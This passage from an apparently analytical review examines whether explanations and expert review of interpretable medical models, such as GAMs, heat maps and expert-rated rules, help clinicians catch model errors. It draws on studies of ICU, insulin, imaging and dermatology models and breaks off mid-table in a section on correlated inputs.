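Doctors looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) compared with 704. Nagendran and colleagues attribute the difference almost entirely to the recommendation itself. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. The sample was too small to show whether this increase of a quarter was real, so the study is weak evidence that doctors ignore explanations when they suspect a mistake.

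The doctors rejected unsafe advice more often than safe advice. Their final vasopressor doses differed from the AI's by an average of 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute when the advice was unsafe and 0.04 when it was safe. Fluid doses showed no such gap, differing by 155 millilitres per hour when the advice was unsafe and 171 when it was safe. These differences are only a rough guide to rejection, because an extreme recommendation is already further from any sensible dose.

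The experiment cannot show whether the explanations changed any of these decisions, because every doctor saw them. Each patient's explanations were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so at best a doctor could notice that they did not fit the dose. The unsafe doses were so extreme that an experienced doctor could have rejected them without reading anything else. An explanation would be more useful for a wrong dose that looks reasonable.

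The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average. But their ratings of the four types did not correlate with how much they had looked at each type, which is a reason to be cautious about studies that only ask clinicians whether an explanation helped.

### Faulty explanations for insulin doses

In another experiment, He, Ying and colleagues deliberately changed the explanations of a neural network's insulin dose recommendations for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes (*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, 2026). A post hoc method related to Shapley values listed the ten inputs or pairs of inputs that mattered most to each dose.

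Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases, first on their own, then with the AI's dose, and finally with the dose and its explanation. The researchers compared the clinicians' answers with those of three specialists.

| Help available | Average error (units of insulin) | Average confidence (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| AI's dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| AI's dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

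Adding an explanation to the AI's suggested dose did not significantly improve clinicians' accuracy compared with the dose alone. The system improved accuracy more for junior clinicians than for senior ones. Senior clinicians became more confident, although their accuracy changed little.

For ten cases, the researchers then shuffled the explanations so that the listed inputs no longer matched their effects on the dose. Experts checked that the shuffled explanations made no medical sense. The AI's recommended dose stayed the same, and nobody told the clinicians that the explanations had changed. The benefit of the explanations, measured by a score that combined accuracy and confidence, shrank or became negative, especially for junior clinicians.

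This suggests that clinicians paid attention to the content of the explanations. Nagendran and colleagues cite a contrasting result from an experiment with non-clinicians. Advice had more influence when it came with an explanation, but the quality of the explanation seemed to make no difference.

The insulin experiment did not test whether explanations expose wrong predictions, because it paired bad explanations with unchanged doses. The combined score is also hard to interpret, because a clinician who recognised a bad explanation and sensibly became less confident could have received a lower score. With only four junior clinicians, one or two could account for much of the result.

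How the researchers built the normal explanations may be a greater concern. A panel of specialists reviewed early versions, and the researchers then added rules to make the explanations agree with medical knowledge. For example, one patient's insulin dose before lunch had fallen from 6 to 3 units, and their blood glucose after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. The original explanation listed this combination as a reason for a lower dose, but the new rules changed it to a reason for a higher one.

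These rules changed the explanation but not the network that recommended the dose. If the original explanation misdescribed the network, the rules corrected it. But if the network had learned the wrong relationship, the rules hid an unexpected pattern that clinicians needed to see. He and colleagues report that specialists judged the new explanations more medically correct, but this doesn't show whether the explanations described the network more accurately.

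### Fifty-one studies of medical images

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations for medical images. The search covered work up to November 2025. Most of the studies used heat maps or similar methods.

The table covers studies that measured each outcome directly.

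| Outcome | Studies | Studies with a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians understood the explanation | 33 | 25 |
| Clinicians trusted the AI more | 33 | 24 |
| Clinicians made better decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Clinicians found the explanation useful | 22 | 20 |
| Explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong predictions | 6 | 2 |

Of the six studies in the last row, two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one that found harm, ten clinicians went along with the AI 86% of the time, even in cases the researchers had chosen because its predictions were wrong. The AI's effect may be smaller than this suggests, since some of those clinicians might have made the same mistakes without it. In the other, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer, and accuracy fell as the explanations became more detailed.

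Some of the best evidence on accuracy comes from a study of 35 neurosurgeons, who each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without help, 87.7% with the AI's predictions and 88.5% with heat maps added, but the last increase was not statistically significant. When an explanation led a neurosurgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time, so the heat maps led to more good changes than bad ones.

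Ud Din and colleagues also describe an experiment that they left out of their main analysis because its designers made the explanations by hand. In it, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms, and neither heat maps alone nor heat maps with numerical details made them less likely to follow wrong suggestions. In an emergency department, 45 physicians who received predictions and heat maps for real patients with possible COVID-19 did not change their diagnoses. Explanations may therefore also have little effect because clinicians disregard the whole system.

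Much of the research is weak. The median study had only ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated eight studies as having a low risk of bias. They consider an experiment with 118 participants the most rigorous, but those participants were not medical experts. They also describe the lack of randomised controlled trials as a major gap and do not cite the trial by Jabbour and colleagues.

### Studies in which explanations helped

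The two positive safety results in the review come from small studies by Cabitza and colleagues. One gave ten clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis. The other gave 16 clinicians similar past cases, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In both designs, clinicians are meant to weigh alternatives, whereas an ordinary heat map supports a conclusion the AI has already reached.

Other successes are less relevant to catching errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the advice was correct, so any explanation that persuaded people to follow the advice would improve their accuracy, even if it would be just as persuasive when the advice was wrong.

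### Whether the results apply to interpretable models

Someone who favours interpretable models could accept all these results and reply that they mostly concern post hoc explanations, which are the wrong kind. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) likewise limits its criticism to post hoc explanations, which it describes as often unfaithful to the model.

The reply has some force. A heat map over the ribs does not state the rule "80 or over means pneumonia". A clinician has to notice the ribs, realise that they are not evidence of pneumonia and perhaps guess that bone density reveals age. A readable model would show the rule directly. People are also quick to reject some rules once they see them, as they did with race and gender in *How do I fool you?*

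But unfaithful heat maps probably do not explain the result of the trial by Jabbour and colleagues. The heat map in the example came from a network that had learned to predict age, and it highlighted bones, which do show age. If it was hard to use, that was more likely because it did not state the rule.

Stating the rule might not have been enough either. Older people are more prone to pneumonia, and obesity raises the risk of heart failure. A clinician who read "age 80 or over: high risk of pneumonia" might find this sensible and trust the prediction more. The mistake was treating age as decisive, and the clinician would have to judge how much weight age deserved to notice it. The rule about the X-ray filter would have been much easier to reject.

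Readable models and post hoc methods can also produce the same display for a single patient. A hospital could show the largest contributions to a GAM's prediction as a bar chart. If the GAM has no pair terms, a common version of the Shapley value gives exactly the same bars, because each feature's Shapley value is the height of that feature's centred curve at the patient's measurement. Evidence about how clinicians react to such charts is therefore relevant to interpretable models, even when it comes from studies of black boxes.

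This applies much less to heat maps, which are very different from rules and GAMs. It does not apply to model review, and the trials with clinicians do not show whether a review would have caught the biased models before anyone used them.

The apartment experiments tested a readable model, and seeing its formula did not help laypeople catch its errors. Clinicians might be better at recognising a bad reason for a prediction.

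### What a fair test would need

A fair test would use one interpretable model and randomly assign clinicians to three groups. The first group would see the model's predictions and how it reached each one, the second would see only the same predictions, and the third would work without a model. The third group would show how often clinicians make the same mistakes on their own.

A study of whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong predictions would have to include errors that clinicians could find by reading the model, such as a prediction that a pneumonia patient is at low risk because the patient has asthma. It should also include correct predictions based on surprising patterns, because otherwise clinicians could do well by rejecting everything that looked strange. The researchers would need to report clinicians' accuracy separately for right and wrong predictions, and to measure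 clinicians' decisions as well as their trust in the model.

Such a trial would also need to be large. With the design and precision of Jabbour and colleagues' trial, it would need more than 4,000 clinicians to have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of 2.3 points, and about 900 for an improvement of 5 points. Giving each clinician more cases would reduce these numbers, but a trial with ten or twenty participants could detect only a very large effect.

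*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) comes fairly close to this design. Its model estimates the age of a fetus by comparing parts of an ultrasound image with parts of images from its training data. The explanation shows the matching parts used for the estimate, so it is not post hoc. Nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor estimated ages from 65 images, first without the model, then with its predictions, and then with both predictions and explanations.

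Participants' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with predictions and 14.3 with explanations. The second improvement was not significant, and some participants did worse with explanations than without them. Appropriate reliance means relying on the model when its estimate is better than the participant's own and not when it is worse. It rose from 65.8% to 69.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.3).

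The study mainly tested whether people would accept good advice. It included no planted errors, and the model's average error was only 9.4 days, so most participants would have done better by copying it. With explanations, they were more than twice as likely to rely on the model too little as too much. Sonographers normally measure a fetus instead of judging its age by eye, so they also had less expertise to draw on than in their usual work. All participants went through the stages in the same order.

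The model was also only partly interpretable, because participants could see which images it had matched but not how its neural network measured similarity. One participant found the explanations "very confusing", while others said they helped.

No published trial appears to meet all the conditions for a fair test. The apartment experiments had suitable comparison groups and a fully readable model, but their participants were not experts. The trial by Jabbour and colleagues had clinicians and known errors, but its explanations were heat maps.

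## Whether experts who review a model before use agree on what is wrong with it

Doctors who review a whole model before it is used work under better conditions than a doctor checking one prediction on a ward, because they can spend hours on the review, talk to each other and ask how the hospital collected its data. But they have to decide which patterns to remove, and if they disagree, the model used on patients depends on which doctors the hospital asked.

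### Twelve doctors and eight graphs

Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, simulated a review with twelve doctors from the anaesthesia and intensive care department of University Hospital Münster in Germany. The model, a GA2M, predicts whether an intensive care patient will die in hospital. It uses the average and standard deviation of 17 measurements over the first 48 hours, and consists of 34 curves for single inputs and 34 heat maps for pairs of inputs. Two doctors and a machine-learning researcher picked eight of these 68 graphs for the test, four that fitted medical knowledge and four that contradicted it.

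After a ten-minute training video, the twelve doctors answered questions about each graph. They read values correctly 91% of the time. They also answered 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the predicted risk is lower at 35 breaths a minute than at 30, and got 83% right. Someone who knew about two thirds of the answers and guessed the rest would be expected to get the same score. The doctors read the graphs that contradicted medical knowledge about as well as the others.

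For each graph, the doctors also said whether they would include it in the model. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. Alpha was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.10). It was not clearly higher among the four residents, the four specialists or the four doctors with a scientific background.

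Hegselmann and colleagues had expected low agreement, which they attribute to the doctors demanding different levels of clinical validity. Some doctors included many graphs and would have treated the model's output with caution, while others accepted only graphs that matched what they knew.

The doctors in Münster probably disagreed about which graphs were bad, and not only about how strict to be. Suppose they had differed only in strictness, with six keeping all eight graphs and the other six keeping only the four that fitted medical knowledge. Alpha would then be 0.28, well above the top of the confidence interval. The team that chose the graphs had also found it hard to decide which ones contradicted medical knowledge.

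The question may have added to the disagreement, because it asked whether to include a graph "for in-hospital mortality prediction" without saying how the predictions would be used. One doctor could reasonably keep a curve distorted by treatment because it helps predict deaths, while another who imagined using the model to allocate care could reasonably reject it. The doctors also could not see how many patients each part of a curve was based on, because the researchers left this out to keep the task simple. Eight graphs from one model are also a small sample, so agreement might be higher with other graphs or models.

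### A team that removed 18 graphs

Two years later, the Münster group reviewed a model as a team. In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission*, Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) trained an explainable boosting machine, a kind of GA2M, to predict which patients would return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving it. They used 15,589 stays, 5.7% of which were followed by readmission or death in that period. A program then reduced the model to 80 single-variable curves and five pairwise interaction terms.

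The reviewers were a senior intensive care physician, a senior physician responsible for the department's data systems, and the model's developer. Before they started, they agreed on four kinds of problem to look for. They then discussed all 85 graphs in four hours, about three minutes each, and found at least one problem in 33 of them.

| Problem | Graphs with the problem | Removed |
|---|---|---|
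| Nobody could tell what its effect was | 17 | 10 |
| It contradicted medical knowledge | 13 | 6 |
| It came from how the hospital produced the data | 8 | 6 |
| It reproduced unfair differences in care | 0 | 0 |

Some graphs had more than one problem. The team removed 18 graphs, including all five pair terms, and kept 15 others despite their problems.

The most important problem the team caught involved a blood-clotting test. One curve gave a lower risk to patients whose longest clotting time over three days was between 82.5 and 115.5 seconds. The team could see from the distribution of the results that the hospital had changed how it measured clotting in 2019. The dip in risk came from the old procedure for heart-surgery patients and would not hold for future patients, so the team removed all five curves based on the test. Hegselmann and colleagues report that nobody had raised the issue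 before.

The team removed other curves on medical grounds, such as the one for hematocrit, the share of the blood made up of red cells. Risk should rise as hematocrit falls, but the curve showed higher risk between about 25% and 28.5% than on either side. The team kept the curve for age, even though nobody could explain its peak at 60.

The effect on accuracy depends on the starting point. The table shows the ordinary AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model finds the patients who return and raises few false alarms. Random guessing would score about 0.06 on the second measure.

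| Version of the model | Precision-recall area | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 80 single curves | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| With five pair terms added (the version under review) | 0.113 | 0.646 |
| After the review, with 67 single curves | 0.119 | 0.680 |

The review improved on the version the team reviewed, as the researchers say, but the five pair terms had made that version worse, and a developer could have dropped them on the basis of accuracy alone. Compared with keeping all 80 single curves, removing 13 of them lowered the precision-recall area slightly and left the AUC almost unchanged. Both changes are smaller than the variation between repeated runs, which was around 0.02. So the review lowered accuracy little, if at all, and did not clearly raise it.

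The reviewers noticed that they tended to make up explanations for curves without clear evidence. When a graph was hard to understand, they found it harder to justify removing it and were more inclined to trust that the algorithm had found something useful. They also struggled to decide which graphs to remove, since most had at least a minor problem, and settled on those with a clear fault that affected many patients.

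Because the three reviewers decided together, the study cannot show how often they would have agreed if they had worked separately. The researchers expect another team would have made different choices, and suggest that a clear description of the model's use would make the criteria more specific. They also note that the program that shortened the model may have dropped inputs the reviewers needed to see. Without other evidence, a reviewer cannot tell that a curve stands in for a missing input.

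### How much there is to read

The review takes a manageable four hours only because the researchers had already made both models much smaller. The reduced mortality model has 68 graphs, while a version with all 714 available inputs has 714 single curves and 254,540 pair terms. At three minutes per graph, a team would need more than 12,700 hours to review that version, or over six years of full-time work.

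Reviewers would spend almost all of that time on pair terms, which seemed to add little accuracy. Reviewing only the 714 single curves would take about 36 hours. That is feasible for a model that many hospitals will use, though reviewers would probably give the last curve less attention than the first.

Making a model small enough to review can reduce its accuracy. The full mortality model had an AUC of 0.872, and the one with 68 graphs had an AUC of 0.850, about the same as a logistic regression with all 714 inputs. In the readmission study, cutting the model from 1,423 single curves to 80 lowered the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.151 to 0.130 but raised the AUC from 0.652 to 0.681.

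Counting graphs also understates a reviewer's work when inputs overlap. The mortality model had one curve for a patient's total score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures responsiveness, and others for the parts of that score. A reviewer has to judge these curves together, because a strange shape in one may cancel out a strange shape in another.

### Rating rules without seeing the answer

*Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method of that name, which deals with two of the Münster team's difficulties, the workload and the temptation to explain away whatever the graph shows.

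A program first learns a large number of if-then rules and keeps those that best predict the outcome. Each rule picks out a group of patients, such as people over 75 with very low blood pressure and a low coma score. Clinicians see how the group's measurements compare with those of all patients and rate its risk on a five-point scale, from much lower to much higher. They do not see how many people in the group died. The researchers then rank the rules by the clinicians' average rating and again by the actual death rate, and subtract:

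gap = rank in the data − rank according to clinicians

If clinicians rank a group 100th out of 126 for risk and it ranks 51st in the data, the gap is −49. A large gap in either direction makes the rule that defines the group suspect, and the researchers can investigate the rule, delete it or give it less weight.

Clinicians give their ratings before they know what the model has learned, so they have no pattern to rationalise. They also do not have to agree on which rules to keep, because the method averages their ratings. Rating the rules is quick too, as the fifteen clinicians in the original study took an average of 41 minutes to rate 126 rules, or about 20 seconds a rule.

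Two later projects built on the idea. Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, used it to predict when staff could successfully remove the breathing tube from a child on a ventilator. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, adapted it for an intensive care alarm that warns of dangerous drops in blood pressure or oxygen.

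| Study | Raters and rules | Accuracy on data like the training data | Accuracy on other data | Data faults found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gennatas and colleagues | 15 clinicians, 126 rules | Fell as rules were dropped | Rose on recoded records and on later patients | Wrong coma scores; missing oxygen values |
| Digitale and colleagues | 25 clinicians, 46 rules | AUC 0.817 before, 0.814 after | AUC 0.791 before, 0.799 after | No major ones |
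| Wang and colleagues | 3 experts, then 15; 389 rules cut to 180 | F1 score 0.52 before, 0.56 after | F1 score 0.53 after, against 0.46 to 0.48 for a black box | None reported |

The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of emergencies that set off an alarm.

### Which disagreements came from faulty data

Gennatas and colleagues used the records of 24,508 intensive care patients in Boston and looked closely at the twelve rules with the largest gaps. They traced three of these to faults in the data.

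One rule involved the coma score. Staff cannot properly assess the responsiveness of a patient with a breathing tube, and the database gave such patients the lowest possible score. A very low score normally means that someone is gravely ill, so clinicians rated the group as high-risk. But most of the low scores belonged to patients with tubes, 19% of whom died, compared with 28% of patients without a tube who scored below 8. Three more of the twelve rules involved low coma scores, so the same fault may explain them too.

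The other two rules used the ratio of oxygen in a patient's blood to oxygen in the air they are given. A high ratio is a good sign, but in the data it was linked to a higher risk of death. The ratio was missing for 54% of patients, nearly all of whom had no breathing tube, and the researchers had filled the gaps with the average, 332.6. The two rules selected patients with ratios above about 337 and 342, which excluded everyone with a filled-in value, and most of the remaining patients had tubes. Among patients with a ratio above 337, 13% of those with a tube died, compared with 4.6% of those without. The clinicians were right about the physiology, but in this data a ratio above the cutoffs was an indirect sign that a patient was on a ventilator.

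Hundreds of researchers had used this database, and Gennatas and colleagues say the literature had largely ignored the problem with the coma scores. The gap in the rankings led them to the problem, but to find its cause they had to rebuild the same group of patients from a newer version of the database that recorded breathing tubes, and write to the people who maintain the database. Rich Caruana and Sarah Tan had found the problem with the oxygen ratio in earlier work and told Gennatas and colleagues about it.

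The researchers attributed the remaining six of the twelve gaps to the clinicians, who had overestimated the danger of being over 80 for patients who were otherwise stable, and underestimated the danger of high blood urea nitrogen and of high bilirubin, a sign of liver trouble. So at least as many of the largest disagreements came from mistaken clinicians as from faulty records, and a developer who deleted every suspect rule would lose some true ones.

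Even so, deleting the rules with the largest gaps improved the model on a recoded version of the same patients' records and on patients treated over the following four years. It made the model worse on held-back patients from the original dataset, as expected, since their records had the same faults as the rest of that dataset. Deleting too many rules also did harm, and a model limited to the 53 rules with the closest agreement did worse again. Models that used only rules with close agreement needed about 400 training patients to reach their best performance on the recoded records, instead of about 800.

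This is the best evidence in these studies that expert review can improve a model in a way that ordinary testing would miss. Its scope is limited because all the data came from one hospital. The experiment tested whether the model still worked after record-keeping changed and a few years passed, but not whether it had become a safer guide to treatment, which was the worry about asthma.

### Children coming off ventilators

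Digitale and colleagues had data on 1,092 children in two intensive care units in the same academic health system. They trained the model on data from one unit and tested it on data from the other. The 25 raters included doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists. Their ratings accounted for 66% of the variation between rules in how often children came off the ventilator successfully.

This study also divided each gap between the clinicians' answers and the data by the spread of those answers, so a rule looked most suspect when the clinicians agreed with each other but disagreed with the data.

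At the other unit, deleting the three most suspect rules produced a statistically significant gain of 0.007 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.013), but the researchers consider it too small to matter to patients. They tried seven versions of the correction and had no separate dataset for choosing among them, so the figure for the best version may be slightly too high.

Nearly four fifths of the gain came from a single rule, which described lightly sedated children who had been on a ventilator for only 12 hours. The clinicians placed this group 43rd when they ranked 46 groups from least to most likely to come off the ventilator successfully. In the training data, no child in the group came off successfully within the period the model covered. The researchers suspect that the clinicians misread the rule and may have pictured a child whom a doctor had judged ready after 12 hours. The rule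 covered any child still on a ventilator at that point, and most of them were not ready.

But the training data were misleading too. The group's success rate was 20% in the test data from the same unit and 40% at the other unit. Deleting the rule was therefore a good decision, even if the clinicians objected to it for a bad reason. Better accuracy after a review does not prove that the reviewers understood what was wrong.

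The researchers found no major faults in the data and take this as a reason to trust the model, but it is a weak reason because nobody knows how many faults there were to find. They do report a serious limitation in how the outcome was defined. The outcome was whether a child came off the ventilator successfully at a given time, and children counted as failures if nobody had tried to take them off. The model therefore mostly predicted when doctors would decide to remove the tube, not whether the child could have breathed without it. The ratings could not have revealed this, because it affects the meaning of every rule equally and a clinician could rate all 46 rules sensibly without noticing it.

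### Plausible rules in alarm systems

Wang and colleagues trained their alarm on second-by-second recordings from 1,702 patients in Guangzhou. Three experts scored the plausibility of 389 rules. The researchers dropped a rule only if all three experts gave it the lowest score and it was in the least accurate third. This criterion keeps surprising rules that might be discoveries, but it would also keep a rule like the one about asthma, which was implausible but accurate.

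The stated criterion could have removed at most about 130 rules, but 209 were removed, so some must have been removed for other reasons. The paper mentions one other criterion, which excluded rules where the same vital sign was both rising and falling.

A panel of 15 experts then reviewed the remaining 180 rules alongside the cases in which each had raised an alarm. They changed or added conditions and settled conflicts by majority vote. This review gave them a better chance of catching a bad rule than a plausibility score alone would have. Afterwards, a program searched for the best thresholds for the revised rules.

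The F1 score rose from 0.52 to 0.56 over these steps, but it is unclear how much of the rise was due to the experts. The new thresholds might have improved the old rules too, and the comparison did not include a version with new thresholds and no expert changes. On the Boston data, the finished system had a better F1 score than the random forest it came from, a black box made of many decision trees. But it gave less warning, with a median of 20 minutes before the emergency, compared with 30 to 40 minutes for the two better-performing settings of the random forest.

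Experts may find a model's rules plausible even when the method that produced them predicts poorly. In *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients*, Trojan, Laurenzi and colleagues (2024) learned rules from the smartphone diaries of 214 cancer patients to predict unplanned visits to a doctor or hospital. Two oncologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, reviewed seven of the rules and considered six of them reasonable and useful. When the researchers trained the same method on most of the patients and tested it on the rest, it caught 6 of 32 critical situations and raised 122 false alarms, so about 95% of its alarms were wrong.

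The oncologists saw that some rules were too general and suggested adding conditions or a blood test before anyone called the patient in. The researchers could check only one of these changes. With it, the alarms were more precise but caught fewer cases. The doctors were better at improving rules than at writing them. One expert's list of warning signs, drawn up before the program ran, caught none of the unplanned visits in the data.

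### Two dermatologists and five skin-cancer classifiers

All these reviews depended on named inputs, such as age or clotting time, which image classifiers lack. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five neural networks that distinguish melanoma from harmless moles and similar marks. Two came from smartphone apps that anyone could download.

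For each network, the researchers trained an image generator to alter a photograph just enough to change the network's answer. From each photograph, the generator made one version that the network classified as benign and another that it classified as malignant. Two dermatologists, who did not know which version was which, looked at each pair and wrote down every difference they could see. If the "malignant" versions usually had darker moles, the network was presumably using darkness as a sign of cancer.

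The networks generally relied on how dark a mole was and how many colours it contained, as dermatologists do. But they also responded to the texture of the surrounding skin, to hair and to how pink the whole picture was. One network rated pinker pictures as more benign, while another rated them as more malignant. When the researchers used a formula to change the colour balance of 20,260 photographs, the predictions moved in the directions the dermatologists' notes had suggested. Lighting or a camera setting can therefore affect the result.

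Unlike a heat map, this method can reveal a cue that is spread over the whole image, and the dermatologists didn't need to know in advance what to look for. But it can find only differences that a person can see and describe. It also can't always separate causes. All five networks were more likely to predict cancer when the surrounding skin was darker, but the altered images didn't reveal whether the networks were reacting to skin colour or to poor lighting.

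Reviewing 20 pairs of images took about half an hour. At that rate, all 960 pairs (192 photographs, each altered for five networks) would take each dermatologist about 24 hours. The dermatologists had already spent time removing images with visible flaws.

DeGrave and colleagues asked the dermatologists which picture in each pair looked more like melanoma. They did not ask them to approve or reject the networks, which was the question on which the doctors in Münster had disagreed. Scanoma, one of the two apps, matched the dermatologists' answers best, but other networks were better at recognising melanoma, so a reviewer who chose the network that agreed most with the dermatologists would not have chosen the most accurate one.

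### Which premises the reviews support

The argument for transparency depends on experts noticing a bad pattern, understanding it, judging it correctly and acting on it. The evidence from these studies is strongest for the first step. Reviewers found real faults that other users of the data had missed, including the changed clotting test and the wrong coma scores, but they did not rely on a readable model alone. The Münster team also had the distribution of the test results, and the researchers in the Boston study had a ranking that showed which of 126 rules to examine.

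Support for the second step is mixed, because understanding a pattern takes two skills. Most doctors can learn to read a risk graph in ten minutes, but working out how the data came to contain the pattern requires someone who knows the records, such as the physician who ran the data systems in Münster or the people who maintained the Boston database. A panel made up only of good clinicians may lack this knowledge.

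The third step has the weakest support. Twelve doctors agreed on which graphs to keep about as often as they would have by chance, and in the Boston study, half of the largest disagreements between the clinicians and the data were due to the clinicians' mistakes. Averaging many ratings reduces any one doctor's effect on the result, but it does not correct a mistake that most of them share.

Reviewers who had the authority to change the model acted on their judgement. It is still unknown whether their changes made the model safer, because these studies measured how well the models predicted recorded outcomes. None planted known faults in a readable model and counted how many faults the reviewers removed, how many they missed and how many sound patterns they deleted. Without that count, a hospital cannot tell a thorough review from one that found only the obvious problems.

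## Whether surprise can tell an error from a discovery

The twelve doctors in Münster disagreed about which graphs to keep, and there was no ground truth to show who was right. They compared each graph with their medical knowledge. If we expect experts to judge unexpected patterns correctly, we are assuming that this comparison can tell errors from discoveries.

### Expectation as a standard

A reviewer who deletes every pattern that contradicts medical knowledge and keeps the rest can reject true discoveries and accept plausible errors. Such a reviewer would remove the asthma effect, but could also have removed the new sign of sudden cardiac death in electrocardiograms if a readable model had found it. The reviewer would also keep any curve in which treatment had weakened a known risk without reversing it, because the curve would look normal.

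A more open-minded reviewer might accept that the model could be right and the doctors wrong. That reviewer could not treat a conflict with medical knowledge as proof of an error, and would need other evidence. The graph shows what the model does with an input, but not why the records contain the relationship or whether it would hold if doctors acted on it.

Developers face a similar choice when they decide what a model should predict. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* points out that a model trained to reproduce clinicians' assessments treats them as the truth, so it can do no better than the clinicians. A review that removes whatever clinicians find odd can impose the same limit on a model trained on deaths or other outcomes.

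Experts could trust their expectations only when they are well founded. Doctors had good independent reasons to think asthma was dangerous for people with pneumonia, so a pattern suggesting the opposite deserved suspicion. But experts can be confident and wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, and clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong.

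### The jumps at 67 and 86

Experts have no firm expectation about many patterns, such as the two small jumps in the pneumonia model's age curve. Some models in the original project could not use age as a number, so medical experts divided it into ten ranges. One jump falls in the range from 64 to 68 and the other in the range from 84 to 88, and the experts had treated each range as uniform.

Caruana and colleagues offered three explanations, which lead to different predictions and would require different repairs. They suggested the test in the last row of the table, and the other tests follow from the explanations.

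| Explanation | How to test it | What a reviewer might do |
|---|---|---|
| People's activity, insurance and use of health care change when they retire | See whether the jump comes at a different age for people who retire earlier or later | Keep the jump, or replace it with an input for insurance |
| Doctors treat patients over 85 differently | Compare the treatment of equally ill patients just below and just above 85 | Avoid using the curve to decide who gets treatment |
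| The jump is an artefact of the model | Retrain the model on another sample | Smooth the curve |

The second explanation shows why the cause matters. If doctors treat the oldest patients less aggressively, the records overstate the risk these patients would face with full treatment. Using the model to admit high-risk patients would do little harm, but a hospital that used it to withhold care from people who seemed unlikely to survive could cause the deaths the model predicted.

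The graph has error bars, which the researchers produced by training the model on 100 resampled versions of the data. The bars are wider from 86 onwards but fairly narrow between 65 and 70, so the researchers think the jump at 67 may be real. But a narrow bar shows only that the jump would probably reappear if someone applied the same method to similar patients. It doesn't show whether the jump comes from retirement or a change in treatment at the same age, or whether the method itself tends to draw jumps.

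### Equally accurate models with different curves

*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) compared several ways of training a GAM on ten datasets. Spline GAMs draw smooth curves. Tree-based GAMs add up many small decision trees, so their curves can have sharp steps. The fused lasso additive model penalises changes in its curves, which favours flat stretches. The best versions of all three types had almost the same average AUC, between 0.864 and 0.866, but their curves sometimes contradicted each other.

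The researchers trained two tree-based GAMs to predict reoffending from six inputs, using one dataset of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The models differed only in which input was used at each training step. One was trained on the inputs in rotation, while the other always used the input that would reduce the error most. Their AUCs were 0.743 and 0.745, but the first showed a clear effect of race and the second showed almost none.

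The second model may still contain the racial pattern through other inputs that correlate with race. A reviewer checking for racial bias might reject the first model and approve the second, although both were trained on the same data and predicted about equally well. Chang and colleagues say there is no easy way to tell which is closer to the true causes. For bias checks, they prefer the first because it at least makes a possible bias visible. On the same data, the spline GAM showed risk rising strongly with length of stay, while the fused lasso model showed no effect.

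Another of their experiments is directly relevant to the age jumps. In the Boston intensive care records, tree-based GAMs showed dips in the risk of death near systolic blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues attributed these to doctors starting more aggressive treatment at round numbers. They then kept the patients' measurements but replaced the real outcomes with artificial ones from a model with a smooth blood-pressure curve. The tree-based GAMs still showed a drop at 175 and a jump at 225.

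A sharp change at a round number can come from the training method even when the true curve has none. This weakens, but does not rule out, the treatment explanation for two of the three dips. The 2015 pneumonia model was also tree-based, so its jumps at 67 and 86 could come from the training method too.

Smoother curves can hide signs of an error. In the same records, the tree-based and fused lasso GAMs showed a sharp drop in risk at a blood oxygen ratio of about 332, the average used to fill in missing values. The spline GAM blurred this clue to the problem and distorted the curve between about 300 and 600. When Chang and colleagues generated outcomes from known curves, each type of GAM tended to do best on curves that came from its own type, but an analyst with real data does not know which type that is.

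Accuracy does not show which kind of GAM to choose for the pneumonia data either. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues argued that the fine detail in their curves was probably real, because a spline GAM without it was less accurate. But in the later comparison, which Caruana co-wrote, a tree-based GAM scored 0.853 on the pneumonia patients and a spline GAM scored 0.852, a difference much smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

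Training several types of GAM is still a useful check. If a jump appears in only one type, the reviewer has a reason to doubt it. But agreement between models shows only that the pattern is probably in the data, as the asthma effect was.

### How correlated inputs share the credit

A curve can also be unstable because two inputs contain nearly the same information. For example, an invented model has two yes-or-no inputs, diabetes and use of a diabetes drug. Patients with neither score −2, which is a 12% risk of death, and patients with both score −1, which is a 27% risk. If every patient in the records has both or neither, the diabetes and drug terms have to add up to +1, but the data don't determine how to divide that total between them.

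| Version | Diabetes term | Drug term | Risk with both | Risk with diabetes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.0 | 0 | 27% | 27% |
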